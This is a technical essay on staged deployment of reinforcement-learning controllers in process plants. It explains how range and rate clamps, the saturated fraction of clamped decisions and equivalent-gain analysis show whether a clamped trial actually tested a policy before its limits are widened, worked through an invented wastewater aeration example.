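# What time spent against its limits shows about a learned controller before its authority is widened

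## Clamps, raw requests and the decision to widen

A learned controller is software that operates equipment by a rule it acquired from data or from trial and error, whereas a conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Many of the newer learned controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that it earns more. Nobody can tell from inspecting such a network what it will do in every situation, so engineers tend to set tight limits on how far and how fast it may move the equipment, watch it for some weeks, and widen the limits if nothing goes wrong. Those weeks show them the controller's own behaviour if its output stays well inside the limits, but mainly how the plant runs at the limits if the output is beyond them most of the time.

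A *policy* is the rule that turns measurements into actions. *Practical Reinforcement Learning for Controls*, a MathWorks tutorial for control engineers, equates the policy with a traditional controller and the reinforcement learning term "environment" with the plant. In *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on starting up process plants and switching them between product grades, the controller observes the plant's state at each step and selects an action within hard physical bounds. The software then scales that action to physical units. The action is often a setpoint, a target for a flow or temperature that a simpler controller downstream then holds.

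Plants rarely give a learned policy control of the whole setpoint on the first day. They keep a baseline, the value that the operators or the existing controller would have used, and let the policy add a correction to it. Roboticists do something similar. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (2026), a geometric controller pushes a book into a shelf while the learned policy may increase, decrease or redirect each small movement within a bounded range. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) describes an "authority-limited" correction channel beside a stabilising controller. Authority here means the range and speed of movement that the limits leave to the learned part.

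### Range clamps and rate clamps

A clamp is a fixed limit on the controller's output. A range clamp bounds the output's value, and a rate clamp bounds how much the output may change from one step to the next. Industrial software usually has separate settings for the two. For example, APMonitor's *Dynamic Control Tuning*, a guide to controllers that plan their moves with a model of the plant, lists LOWER and UPPER for the absolute bounds and DMAX for the rate of change.

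The number that the policy computes is the *raw request*. The number that reaches the plant is the *executed action*. Between them sits the *limiter*, which enforces the clamps. With a baseline b and a clamp width α (how far the output may go to either side of the baseline, as a fraction of it), a range clamp does this:

executed action = the raw request, if it lies between b(1 − α) and b(1 + α); otherwise whichever of those two limits is nearer.

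Clamps are the simplest limiters but not the only ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes systems that check each suggested action and replace any that fails with a randomly chosen safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. Engineers can also restrict a policy's authority without clipping its actions. In *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control* (2022), the plant receives a weighted sum of the existing controller's move and the learned controller's. In the factory energy system examined in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), the engineers allowed only a discrete set of setpoints, which made operation steadier but removed some of the freedom the policy needed to find savings.

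### From advice to closed loop

A learned controller introduced in stages normally starts with no authority. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from the vendor Yokogawa, describes the sequence at a Japanese butadiene plant where operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. The team trained the policy on a simulator built from plant data, and retrained it whenever the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. After that, the policy drove the valves directly within rule-based limits. The old alarms and interlocks (automatic safety cut-outs) stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

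At many plants, the software still only advises operators. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in Singapore in which the software only informs operators, and any further step will follow a review of the results. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that automatic transfer of the models' results to the plant controls is still in development at Evonik's C4 chemicals sites in Marl and Antwerp. Under Evonik's published method, operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything.

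An even more cautious version, the "advisor mode" in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025), runs a controller alongside a recorded production batch and compares the controller's proposals with what the plant actually did. But the controller's own internal model has to predict what those proposals would have led to.

In the advice stage, the operator is effectively the limiter, because the recommendation is the raw request and whatever the operator types in is the executed action. In closed-loop operation, fixed clamps take over that role. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA with Australian and other partners, advises plant owners to test away from production first, limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and set thresholds for falling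 back to conventional control.

A learned controller can gain authority over more equipment. At a Saudi gas plant, Yokogawa extended its learned controllers from one subsection of the unit to another, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. A controller can also gain authority over the same equipment when its clamps are loosened, which is the kind of growth at issue here. A *stage* is a period at one fixed set of clamps, and it ends when somebody decides to widen, hold or narrow them.

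### An invented aeration basin

The plant in this example and its numbers are invented, but the setting is realistic enough. *Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control* reports a full-scale wastewater process under a control policy inspired by reinforcement learning. In our example, a wastewater works blows air through a basin so that bacteria can break down ammonia. Too little air lets ammonia through to the river. Too much wastes electricity, which matters because aeration commonly uses about half of such a plant's energy. The baseline airflow is 10,000 cubic metres an hour. A learned controller trims that setpoint every five minutes, and in the first stage a range clamp holds the trim to ±2%, so the airflow stays between 9,800 and 10,200. The managers plan to widen the clamp to ±5% and then to ±10%.

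Thirty days of five-minute decisions make 8,640. At the end of the stage the log gives these counts:

| Raw request | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| At or beyond the upper clamp | 5,060 | 58.6% |
| At or beyond the lower clamp | 124 | 1.4% |
| Free (between the clamps) | 3,456 | 40.0% |

The *saturated fraction*, f, is the share of decisions in which the raw request lies at or beyond a clamp. Here f is (5,060 + 124) / 8,640, or 60%. Of the 5,184 saturated decisions, 5,060, or 97.6%, were at the upper clamp. The stage had no alarms, limit violations or operator takeovers, so it counts as a *clean trial*.

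A figure of 60% is plausible, since limiters in real systems do act that often. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) mentions earlier work on robot arms with many joints in which a safety shield was active about 70% of the time. That shield's limits changed with the state of the arm, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

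The usual plant statistics wouldn't draw attention to such a figure either. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020) explains how to compute a "service factor" from a week of one-minute data. Each minute scores 0 if the controller is in manual mode or its status shows that it isn't really in use, and 1 otherwise. The service factor is the average, and anything above 90% is good. The aeration controller was in automatic mode with normal status all month, so it would score 100%. Computing f takes the same kind of spreadsheet, with a different test in each row.

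### What the clean month tested

If f had been 100%, all of it at the upper clamp, the airflow setpoint would have stayed at 10,200 all month. A well-trained policy would have produced that result, but so would a policy reading a dead sensor that pinned its output high, or a constant setpoint with no policy at all. A clean month would show that the basin runs acceptably on 2% more air and that the limiter and wiring work. That is useful to know, but it is almost no evidence of what the policy would do with limits of ±5%.

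Process engineers have seen an older form of this. In *Switching off*, Boder describes a large optimisation scheme at a refinery that the operators had switched off and left off. Over time they had clamped most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. He calls the result a kind of "setpoint control", in which whoever enters the limits is running the unit.

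With 60% of decisions saturated, the invented case is less extreme. In the other 3,456 decisions, the policy's correction reached the plant unchanged and no harm followed. But those decisions are not a fair sample of the rest, because they were made when the policy computed a small correction, and the basin never had more than 2% extra air at the time. Given the same readings, a clamp at ±5% would have left them unchanged but could have altered nearly all of the 5,184 saturated ones. (A different airflow would soon have changed the readings too.) Widening the clamp therefore releases behaviour that the month did not test. How many clean days would make up for that is a statistical question, and the answer depends on whether those days tested the policy at all.

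### Counting each limit separately

Quite different patterns of saturation can produce the same f. If the 5,184 saturated decisions had split evenly between the upper and lower clamps, f would still be 60%, but their effects on mean airflow would have cancelled out. With the actual split, they raised the month's mean airflow by about 1.1% of baseline. An even split suggests a controller that swings from one limit to the other, while a lopsided split suggests one that consistently pushes in one direction. Managers would want to ask different questions about each before widening the controller's authority.

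Rate clamps also need their own count. Suppose the example also has a rate clamp that limits each decision to a change of 50 cubic metres an hour from the last executed action. If the airflow stands at 10,000 and the policy requests 10,140 three times in a row, the executed actions are 10,050, 10,100 and 10,140. The first two decisions hit the rate clamp, though every request was inside the range clamp, so widening the range to ±5% would not have changed any of the executed actions. If the policy kept requesting 10,900, which is beyond both clamps, the rate clamp would set the airflow for the first few steps and the range clamp would set it after that. The total f should count a decision that exceeds both clamps only once, and the log should record which limit set the value.

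Changing only one clamp can also alter the effect of the other. Under that rate clamp, the airflow takes 20 minutes to return from +2% to baseline. If the managers widen the range to ±10% and leave the rate unchanged, returning from either limit takes 100 minutes. A rate clamp that was harmless in the first stage can therefore prevent a quick correction in the third.

### What to log

CISA recommends an audit trail of an AI system's operating data, with timestamps, inputs and outputs. For a clamped controller "output" is ambiguous, since it could mean the raw request or the executed action, and plants that keep only one will naturally keep what went to the equipment. The invented log shows the cost. Here are three raw requests from the same month, with the airflow that each clamp width would have let through:

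| Raw request | Executed at ±2% | Would pass at ±5% | Would pass at ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,210 | 10,200 | 10,210 | 10,210 |
| 10,900 | 10,200 | 10,500 | 10,900 |
| 13,000 | 10,200 | 10,500 | 11,000 |

A record of executed actions shows 10,200 three times. An engineer can still use it to estimate f, by counting how often the airflow sat exactly at a limit, and can tell the upper limit from the lower. But the engineer cannot recover the *pressure* (the direction and distance by which the raw request exceeds the clamp) in full, because the distance is missing. That distance was 10 cubic metres an hour in the first row and 2,800 in the last, and it is most of what one would like to know when deciding about ±5%. If the limiter substitutes a random or failsafe action, the engineer cannot recover the direction either.

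Training can lose information in the same way. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A limiter that moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one maps many raw requests to the same executed action, so they all earn the same reward, however far outside the limit they were. If the limiter is part of the environment during training, the agent learns an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded world. The reward would have given a policy trained behind the ±2% clamp no reason to prefer 10,210 to 13,000. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), a proposal for robots that keep learning from their own attempts, accordingly requires the training record to keep the correction the policy chose and forbids relabelling a clipped physical command as that choice.

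A usable log therefore holds, for every decision, the raw request, the executed action, the active limit (if any) and the state of the plant. It should also hold the clamp settings at the time, since operators at Boder's refinery changed theirs gradually. The plant state shows whether 5,060 decisions at the upper clamp cluster in storms or are spread over the whole month, which affects how to interpret them. Engineers who have kept every input and the exact version of the policy can also recompute missing raw requests later, as long as the policy has no random element.

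Some designs make the raw request harder to find. *Policy Decorator* (2024), a method for refining large robot policies, uses a squashing function inside the learned part to keep its correction between −α and α. No output can exceed that bound, so counting outputs beyond it would put f at zero. The engineer has to log the value before the squashing or count outputs very close to the bound. Raising α from 2% to 5% also multiplies every correction by 2.5, including small ones that had looked settled, whereas widening an ordinary clamp leaves requests inside the old limits unchanged.

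A proper log gives the managers of the aeration basin three signals: how often the requests reached a clamp (60% of decisions), in which direction and how far they went beyond it (nearly always upwards, by 10 to 2,800 cubic metres an hour in the rows above), and how the trial turned out (clean). The frequency is harder to interpret than it looks, because clamping weakens the feedback between the plant and the controller, and that feedback helps to produce the requests.

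## How clamping changes a feedback loop

The clamped command affects the measurements on which the policy bases its later requests, so the same policy would have made different requests under different limits. Control engineers have studied limited actuators for more than half a century, mostly with simple controllers whose response is proportional to the error. Their results explain much of what we can and cannot learn from the saturated fraction f.

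### Gain and instability

The *gain* of a controller is the size of its correction per unit of error, and the error is the difference between the plant's output and its target. Suppose a controller measures the error once per step and subtracts the gain times the error from the output. With a gain of 0.5, the error halves every step. With a gain of 1.5, each correction overshoots the target, but the error still halves in size and dies out. With a gain of 2.5, the loop is unstable. Each correction leaves an error 1.5 times as large on the opposite side of the target, so an initial error of 0.1 grows to nearly 6 in ten steps.

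With a clamp that limits each correction to 1 in either direction, the error goes 0.1, −0.15, 0.23, −0.34, 0.51 and then stops growing, because the next requested correction is 1.27 and only 1 gets through. From then on, the error alternates between about −0.49 and 0.51. The controller is just as unstable as before, but the plant wobbles by only about half a unit either way. Widening the clamp to 5 increases the wobble to about 2.5.

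Most real plants respond gradually instead of in one step, and this lag lowers the highest gain at which the loop stays stable. A late correction acts on an error that has already changed, and a correction half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction.

### Replacing the clamp with an average gain

A clamp passes small requests at full strength and cuts large ones, so no single gain describes it exactly. The usual approximation is to pick the constant N for which N times the request comes closest, on average, to the executed action. This is the *equivalent gain*: the fraction of the controller's own response strength that remains after clamping. Ching, Eun and colleagues, in *Quasilinear Control*, a textbook on loops with imperfect actuators and sensors, build their whole method on it. They call the step stochastic linearization and measure closeness by the mean squared error. For requests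 that average zero, minimising that error gives

N = average of (request × executed action) / average of (request²).

If the requests follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, N also equals the average slope of the clamp. That slope is 1 between the limits, where a request one unit higher produces an action one unit higher, and 0 beyond them, where a higher request changes nothing. The average of a quantity that is 1 inside the limits and 0 outside is simply the probability of being inside. Hence

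N = 1 − f.

For a Gaussian request with mean zero and standard deviation σ, Ching, Kabamba and Meerkov, in *Recovery of Linear Performance in Feedback Systems with Nonlinear Instrumentation*, give the formula N = erf(α/(√2·σ)), where erf is the standard error function and α is in the same units as the request. This is the familiar probability that a Gaussian variable lies within α of its mean:

| Clamp width α | Equivalent gain N | Saturated fraction f |
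|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.38 | 62% |
| σ | 0.68 | 32% |
| 2σ | 0.95 | 4.6% |

In the invented aeration basin, f was 60%, so N would be 0.4. The effect on the basin was the same as turning the policy's gain down to 40% of its real value for the month. The requests mostly pressed upwards, which breaks the assumption of a zero mean, but *Stochastic Linearization of Multivariate Nonlinearities* (Brahma and Ossareh, 2018) reviews the version of the method for that case. That version includes a constant bias alongside the gain, and the gain is still the average slope, so N = 1 − f still holds as long as the requests are Gaussian.

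In a closed loop, N and σ determine each other. The size of the requests determines N, N determines how strongly the controller corrects the plant, and the state of the plant determines the size of the next requests. Engineers solve for both together by guessing N and refining the guess until the two values are consistent.

Ching and colleagues know of no rigorous bound on the approximation's error, so they tested it on 5,000 randomly generated loops with clamped actuators. The predicted standard deviation of the plant's output was within 5% of the simulated one in 71.4% of the loops and more than 10% off in 9.2%. The large errors occurred when the signals were far from Gaussian. The test used simple first- and second-order plants with a constant-gain controller.

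### An unstable controller with a calm plant

*Saturated Root Locus* (2008), by the same three researchers, Ching, Kabamba and Meerkov, works through an example that is important for clamped trials. The plant is 1/(s(s+1)(s+2)). Each factor in the denominator represents a stage that responds gradually. The first accumulates its input, like a tank, and the other two lag by one time unit and half a time unit. By standard algebra, a loop around this plant is unstable above a gain of 6 (the paper prints 5.96). The controller multiplies the error by a constant K to make the output follow a random reference signal with a standard deviation of 1. The clamp is at ±1.

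On average, stability depends on the controller's gain after clamping, K·N. Without a clamp, this gain would exceed 6 as soon as K did. With the clamp, K·N never exceeded 0.722 in the study, however large K became. Once the requests are much larger than the clamp, doubling K doubles their size, which halves N and leaves K·N unchanged.

The bound can be turned round to give f. If K·N is at most 0.722, then f is at least 1 − 0.722/K:

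| Controller gain K | Stable without the clamp? | Smallest possible f |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | 86% |
| 6 | borderline | 88% |
| 7.2 | no | 90% |
| 12 | no | 94% |

A controller with a gain of 12 is at twice the stability limit for this plant, yet behind the clamp the averaged loop behaves like one with a gain of 0.7. An engineer who looked only at the plant would see sluggish tracking and no sign of danger. The log of raw requests gives only an ambiguous warning, because f exceeds 90% for any gain above about 7.2, but the stable controller in the first row also spends at least 86% of its time at the limits. In this set-up, a high f means that the trial has hardly exercised the controller's real gain and so can't show whether that gain is safe.

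A more careful use of the same method would not settle the question either. Ching and colleagues prove that the equivalent gain always stays below the stability limit for plants of this kind, provided the equation for N has a single solution. The averaged loop is therefore stable for every K, including values that would make the loop unstable without the clamp.

### Oscillations that the clamp keeps small

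The reference signal in that example was large and kept throwing the requests from one limit to the other. Take it away and leave the same plant with K = 12, and an oscillation like the one in the step-by-step example appears. The tool for it is the *describing function*, which is the equivalent gain again, calculated for a sine wave instead of random noise. Wang (2017), in *Analyzing Oscillators using Describing Functions*, derives it for a clamp. A request that swings with amplitude A, larger than α, has

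N(A) = (2/π)·[arcsin(α/A) + (α/A)·√(1 − (α/A)²)].

A steady oscillation needs a loop that neither amplifies nor damps it. For this plant, that means K·N(A) = 6, so N(A) must be 0.5. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Solving N(A) = 0.5 gives α/A = 0.404, so the request swings to 2.475α on either side of zero.
2. The request is 12 times the plant's output, so the output swings by 2.475α/12, or about 0.21α.
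3. The plant delays a sine wave by exactly half a cycle when its frequency is √2 radians per time unit, which sets the period at 2π/√2, about 4.4 time units.
4. A sine wave of amplitude 2.475α lies beyond ±α for a share 1 − (2/π)·arcsin(0.404) of each cycle. So f is about 73%, split evenly between the two limits.

This oscillation sustains itself, and Wang explains why. If the amplitude grows a little, N falls and the loop damps the swing back to its old amplitude. If the amplitude shrinks, N rises and the swing builds up again. In a real loop, a trace of noise is enough to start the oscillation.

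The clamp width α multiplies every amplitude and appears nowhere else, so a clamp five times as wide makes the output swing five times as large and leaves the period and f unchanged. This holds even without the sine-wave approximation, because if signals satisfy the equations of a loop in which everything except the clamp is linear, the same signals multiplied by five satisfy them with a clamp five times as wide. Suppose the plant has an alarm at an output error of 0.5. The swing is 0.21 with α = 1, which never sets off the alarm, and 1.03 with α = 5, which sets it off in every cycle.

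The output also says very little about how unstable the controller is. The same calculation for three gains gives:

| Controller gain K | Output swing | Saturated fraction f |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (10% above the limit) | 0.19α | 39% |
| 12 (twice the limit) | 0.21α | 73% |
| 24 (four times the limit) | 0.21α | 87% |

An engineer could tell these controllers apart by their raw requests or by f, but not by their output or the plant's behavior.

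The 73% is lower than the 94% for the same gain in the previous example. There, the reference signal drove the requests to a typical size of 13 times the clamp width, and such heavy saturation left too little effective gain to sustain an oscillation. A busy month can therefore suppress an oscillation that would appear on a quiet night, so a trial with no oscillation under heavy disturbance is weaker evidence than it seems that the loop will not oscillate in quieter conditions.

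The accuracy of these predictions depends on the plant. Tebaldi and Zanasi (2026), in *An Approach for the Qualitative Graphical Representation of the Describing Function*, call the method non-rigorous and recommend it for quick qualitative work. It ignores the higher-frequency components that clipping adds to a sine wave, which is safe when the plant filters them out. The plant above weakens a component at three times the oscillation's frequency about 14 times more than it weakens the oscillation itself, so the error should be small. When Wang applied the method to an electronic ring oscillator with much squarer waves, the predicted amplitude was 3% too high, but the predicted period was about 25% too long.

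A more detailed model behaves the same way. *Limit Cycle PIO Analysis with Asymmetric Saturation*, a study of oscillations caused by pilots, simulates the NT-33A, a US Air Force research aircraft, with the pilot represented as a constant gain. The loop becomes unstable at a pilot gain of about 8.8. Above that, the limit on the control stick's travel turns the runaway motion into a steady oscillation. Raising the pilot gain from 9 to 20 increased the simulated swing of the aircraft's nose only from 5.3 to 8.6 degrees. The stick's equivalent gain fell from 0.98 to 0.44, so the product of the two gains stayed close to 8.8. The describing function predicted swings of 5.3 and 7.6 degrees, which is accurate under light saturation and 11% low under heavy saturation. When the study also limited the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose, the swing at a gain of 9 dropped to 2.6 degrees, but the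 oscillation continued.

### How f should change when the clamp widens

f can be high because outside disturbances push the requests beyond the clamp, or because the loop itself does. Widening the clamp affects f differently in these two cases, so the change in f between stages is more informative than its value in any one stage.

With disturbances, more requests fall within a wider clamp, so f decreases. If the requests are Gaussian and f = 60%, α is 0.52σ. Making the clamp 2.5 times as wide, as in the step from ±2% to ±5% in the aeration example, raises α to 1.31σ and reduces f to 19% if σ is unchanged.

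But σ rarely stays unchanged, because a controller with more authority corrects the plant better and has smaller errors to respond to. Consider a tank whose level wanders because of a random inflow, under a controller that acts in proportion to the error in the level. In this loop σ is proportional to 1/√N. Starting again from f = 60%, the wider clamp lets N rise from 0.40 to 0.96, the requests shrink by about a third, and f ends up near 4%. In a healthy loop of this kind, 19% is therefore a pessimistic forecast. The table sets these cases beside the self-sustained oscillation:

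| Clamp width | Gaussian requests, σ unchanged | Tank, where σ shrinks | Self-sustained oscillation, K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| 2.5α | 19% | 4% | 73% |
| 5α | 0.9% | under 0.01% | 73% |

If f barely changes after a widening, oscillation is one possible explanation, and it is easy to check in the log. The requests would alternate between the two limits with a steady period, and the swings in the plant's output would have grown in proportion to the clamp's width.

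Other things can also keep f high. In the random-reference example with K = 12, the requests were so much larger than the clamp that a width of 2.5 would lower f only from 94% to about 85%, again with σ unchanged. A dead sensor that pins the output high leaves f at 100% at any width smaller than the requests. The change in f separates the harmless case, where f falls about as fast as it should, from a group of cases that all need a closer look.

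The change may also be abrupt. The equation for N can have several solutions, each corresponding to a kind of behaviour, and Ching and colleagues warn that such loops jump between these behaviours in partly unpredictable ways. They recommend choosing a controller that avoids the problem, which is hard to do when the controller is a trained network. In such a loop, a smooth trend in f over two or three stages would not reliably predict f at the next stage.

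### How wide a clamp needs to be

*Selecting the level of actuator saturation for small performance degradation* (Eun, Gökçek and colleagues, 2001) gives a rule of thumb for how wide an actuator's limits must be to have little effect on an ordinary controller designed without them. To keep the loss of performance below 10%, α should be at least 2σ. By the table above, a Gaussian request then spends less than 5% of its time at the limits.

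The rule assumes a linear plant, a controller designed by linear methods and a random disturbance to reject. Also, σ is the standard deviation of the request in the unclamped design. An engineer running a clamped trial doesn't have that number, because the log gives the σ of the clamped loop, which may be quite different.

In the tank at f = 60%, the clamped requests have a σ about 1.6 times that of the unclamped loop. If the engineers put this logged σ into the rule, the rule gives a clamp 3.8 times as wide as the current one. The correct σ gives 2.4 times, and at that width the level varies only about 3% more than it would with no clamp. For a self-sustained oscillation, the rule gives no valid width. The clamp itself sets the size of the requests, so the logged σ grows in proportion to α, and the unclamped loop has no settled σ. Engineers who kept widening the clamp to reach 2σ would never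 get there, and the plant would swing harder at every stage.

A simulator can supply the unclamped σ if it models the plant accurately in the region the clamp has kept the real plant out of. The trial has produced no data from that region to check the simulator against.

Controllers can also compensate for a clamp, which can cause problems when the clamp is removed. Ching and colleagues showed that engineers can often restore a clamped loop to its designed performance by raising the controller's gain until K·N returns to its intended value. They call this boosting, and it works when α exceeds about 1.25 times the unclamped σ. In their example, a clamp and an insensitive sensor together raised the standard deviation of the output from 0.50 to 0.58, and multiplying the controller's gain by 1.325 brought it back to 0.50.

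This can happen in a learned controller without anyone intending it. A policy trained behind a tight clamp is rewarded for the executed actions, so training could well favour a gain that is right after clamping but too high without it. When the clamp widens, N rises towards 1 and the full gain acts on the plant for the first time. A gain 1.3 times the intended one would often be harmless, since engineers usually leave a larger margin than that. But with f at 60%, full compensation would mean a gain 2.5 times the intended one, which would make many loops unstable.

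### When the clamp makes a good controller look bad

In the examples so far, the clamp made the controller look better than it was. A clamp can also make a good controller perform badly, so that a disappointing trial leads the managers to abandon a policy that would have worked with wider limits.

Sometimes the clamp is too narrow for the task. Ching and colleagues give an example in which a controller with a gain of 150 must follow a moving reference. The output tracks well with α = 0.2 but trails far behind with α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, the plant can sustain a speed of only 0.6 units per time unit, while the reference typically moves at about 0.7, so no controller could have kept up. In this trial f would have been above 99%, and the result is best read as a measurement of the clamp.

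Rate clamps do subtler damage because they delay the action as well as shrinking it. Marino, Wang and Sodja (2024), in *Nonlinear analysis of combined rate and acceleration limits effect on actuator performance*, worked out how an actuator with a limited speed follows a sine wave. The result depends on r, the maximum speed allowed divided by the maximum speed requested. Between r = 1 and about 0.72, the peaks still arrive on time and at full height. Below 0.72, they arrive late and lose height. Below 0.537, the actuator always moves at its maximum speed, and its output is a triangle wave with a height of (π/2)·r times the requested one and a lag of arccos((π/2)·r). As r approaches zero, the lag approaches 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle.

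In the aeration example, the rate clamp let the airflow change by at most 50 cubic metres an hour every five minutes. If the policy requests a swing of 200 above and below the baseline every 50 minutes, r is about 0.4. The airflow then swings only about 125 above and below the baseline, and its peaks come about seven minutes late. The same swing over a day would pass through unchanged. A rate clamp therefore interferes most with quick corrections, which often keep a loop stable.

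In the plant from the earlier examples, a controller gain of 2 is a third of the stability limit, and every disturbance dies out if there is no clamp. If a clamp lets the executed action change by at most R per time unit, small disturbances still die out, but once the output swings by more than about 3R, the corrections arrive so late that each swing is larger than the last. The operators would see a growing oscillation and blame the controller, when raising R would have fixed it.

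The type of limiter also matters. Hess and Snell compare a rate-limited actuator with a software limiter that only stops excessive rates from reaching the actuator. The software limiter leaves saturation as soon as the request slows down, even if the output has not caught up with it. The rate clamp in the aeration example measures each change from the last executed action, so the airflow does catch up. Two plants with the same nominal rate limit can therefore behave differently, and the log should record which kind of limiter was in use.

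A tight clamp can be dangerous when the plant is unstable by itself, like a balanced pole or a reactor whose heat speeds up the reaction that produces it. Suppose an error of size x grows at a rate of x per time unit, and the controller can push back with at most α = 1. If a disturbance takes x to 1.2, the error keeps growing even when the controller pushes back fully, at first at 0.2 per time unit and then faster. The width of the clamp therefore limits how large a disturbance any controller can recover from. *Performance limitations for unstable SISO plants* (Havre and Skogestad) derives lower bounds on the control action that such plants require.

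In *Feedforward for stabilization*, Hovd and Bitmead simulate a controller that can stabilise an unstable plant when its own output is unlimited. With the output limited to ±1, a single step disturbance pushes it to the limit and the plant diverges, because once the inputs saturate, "feedback is broken". The disturbance alone would have caused an acceptable error, so the controller was using its limited authority on an unnecessary correction. Hovd and Bitmead then measured the disturbance and used the measurement to keep the output off its limits. This worked without any more authority for a disturbance that did not itself excite the instability.

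A clamp of ±2% around a sound baseline carries little risk in an aeration basin, which isn't unstable in this sense, because the baseline alone would keep the plant running. Starting with tight limits is bad advice for a plant that needs active stabilisation, unless the baseline controller stabilises it with its own authority, outside the learned controller's clamp.

### Where the theory stops fitting neural policies

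These results all come from controllers with a known, constant gain, which a neural policy doesn't have. It may respond weakly near the usual operating point and strongly elsewhere, so the scaling argument fails. A clamp five times as wide lets the plant reach states where the network may respond quite differently, and a self-sustained oscillation could grow by more or less than a factor of five, or stop. N still describes how the clamp changed the logged requests, but the gain it multiplies is unknown and varies with the state.

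The requests may not be Gaussian either, and then N = 1 − f fails. In the earlier oscillation with K = 12, f was 73%, which would make N equal to 0.27, but the true value was 0.5. A sine wave spends much of its time near its peaks, only moderately beyond the clamp, so clipping lowers N less than f suggests. Rare, enormous requests have the opposite effect. One of the logged requests in the aeration basin was 13,000 cubic metres an hour, 30% above the baseline. A Gaussian fitted to the counts at the two clamps would have a mean 2.4% above the baseline and a standard deviation of 2.0%. That puts the request more than 13 standard deviations out, which would practically never happen in 8,640 decisions. The same Gaussian predicts that f would fall to about 10% with the clamps at ±5%, and this one request is a reason to distrust that prediction. Engineers who have the raw requests can calculate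 N directly from the ratio of averages given earlier, after subtracting the mean from both signals.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) limits the policy's output with a tanh squashing function, whose gain fades gradually as the output approaches its limits. When the output is at 90% of its limit, the slope of the tanh curve is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so about four-fifths of the response to a further change is gone. For a policy with a squashing function at its output, N is still an average slope, but f no longer measures it.

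Some methods analyze the network itself instead of an average gain. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, bound how steeply each unit of the network can respond within a limited range of inputs. From these bounds they calculate a region of starting states from which the plant is certain to return to rest, and they demonstrate the method on a simulated pendulum and on vehicle steering. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) handles the clamp exactly. Clipping can be written as two extra network layers of ReLU units, which pass positive values and block negative ones, so a program can trace which states lead where with the clamp included.

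Both methods need a mathematical model of the plant, and their guarantees hold only for that model and the clamp settings used in the calculation. Being able to choose those settings helps when engineers are considering a wider clamp, because they can run the analysis at ±5% before operating the plant there. Many process plants have no such model, so their engineers have to work from the raw requests and next examine the split between the two limits.

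## What the direction and size of the pressure mean

In the aeration basin, nearly all the saturated decisions pressed on the upper clamp. If they had alternated between the two limits, the likely cause would have been an oscillation. Pressure in one direction sometimes means that the basin needs more air than the clamp allows, but a faulty probe, a badly written reward or a policy that has changed since commissioning can produce the same log. In those cases, a wider clamp lets more of the error reach the plant.

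### Four causes and how to tell them apart

The best operating point may lie beyond the clamp. If the basin costs least to run at 10,600 cubic metres an hour, a well-trained policy will press upwards against a clamp set at 10,200.

A sensor or model may be biased. If the ammonia probe reads too high, the policy adds air to remove ammonia that isn't there. The policy also adds too much air if its training simulator underestimates how much ammonia each cubic metre of air removes.

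The reward may be wrong, for example because it penalises ammonia but leaves out the electricity bill. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) worked out how the best action depends on the reward's penalty for acting, assuming a plant whose rate of change depends linearly on the action. With no penalty, the best action is nearly always at one of its limits. A penalty proportional to the action's size makes the best action either zero or a limit, and a penalty proportional to its square generally makes intermediate values best. Engineers can therefore catch some wrong rewards by reading the reward formula.

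Finally, the policy may have drifted while clamped, but only if its weights were still updating during the trial.

Engineers can test whether the best operating point is beyond the clamp by making small steps inside it. They hold the airflow at +1% on some days and +2% on others, in random order, and compare the full running cost, with ammonia measured in the laboratory. If the cost is still falling at +2%, the best point probably lies further out, though the test doesn't show how far. Daily variation in the sewage can easily hide the effect of a 1% change in air, so the test may take weeks. Bernardino's doctoral thesis on control structures that switch objectives automatically proposes a way to estimate the slope of the steady-state cost with respect to the plant's inputs, which is the quantity these steps measure.

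The same days also test the reward. If the reward rises between +1% and +2% while the full cost also rises, the reward does not match the managers' aims. A biased probe can produce the same pattern, because the reward uses its readings. Engineers can check for this bias by replacing the logged readings with laboratory values, running the log through the policy again, and seeing whether the requests fall back inside the clamps.

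Running every saved version of the policy on the same set of recorded plant states checks for drift. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared policies for a simulated standing dog in this way. Changing the set of states moved a policy's share of near-limit actions by at most 6.4 percentage points, while the difference between training methods was 35 points. A small change in f from one month to the next may therefore come from different plant conditions, and using a fixed set of states rules out that explanation.

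| Cause | Full cost still falling at the clamp? | Reward still rising at the clamp? | Corrected readings bring requests back inside? | Requests larger on the same recorded states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best point beyond the clamp | yes | yes | no | no |
| Biased sensor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Wrong reward | no | yes | no | no |
| Drift while clamped | no | no | no | yes |

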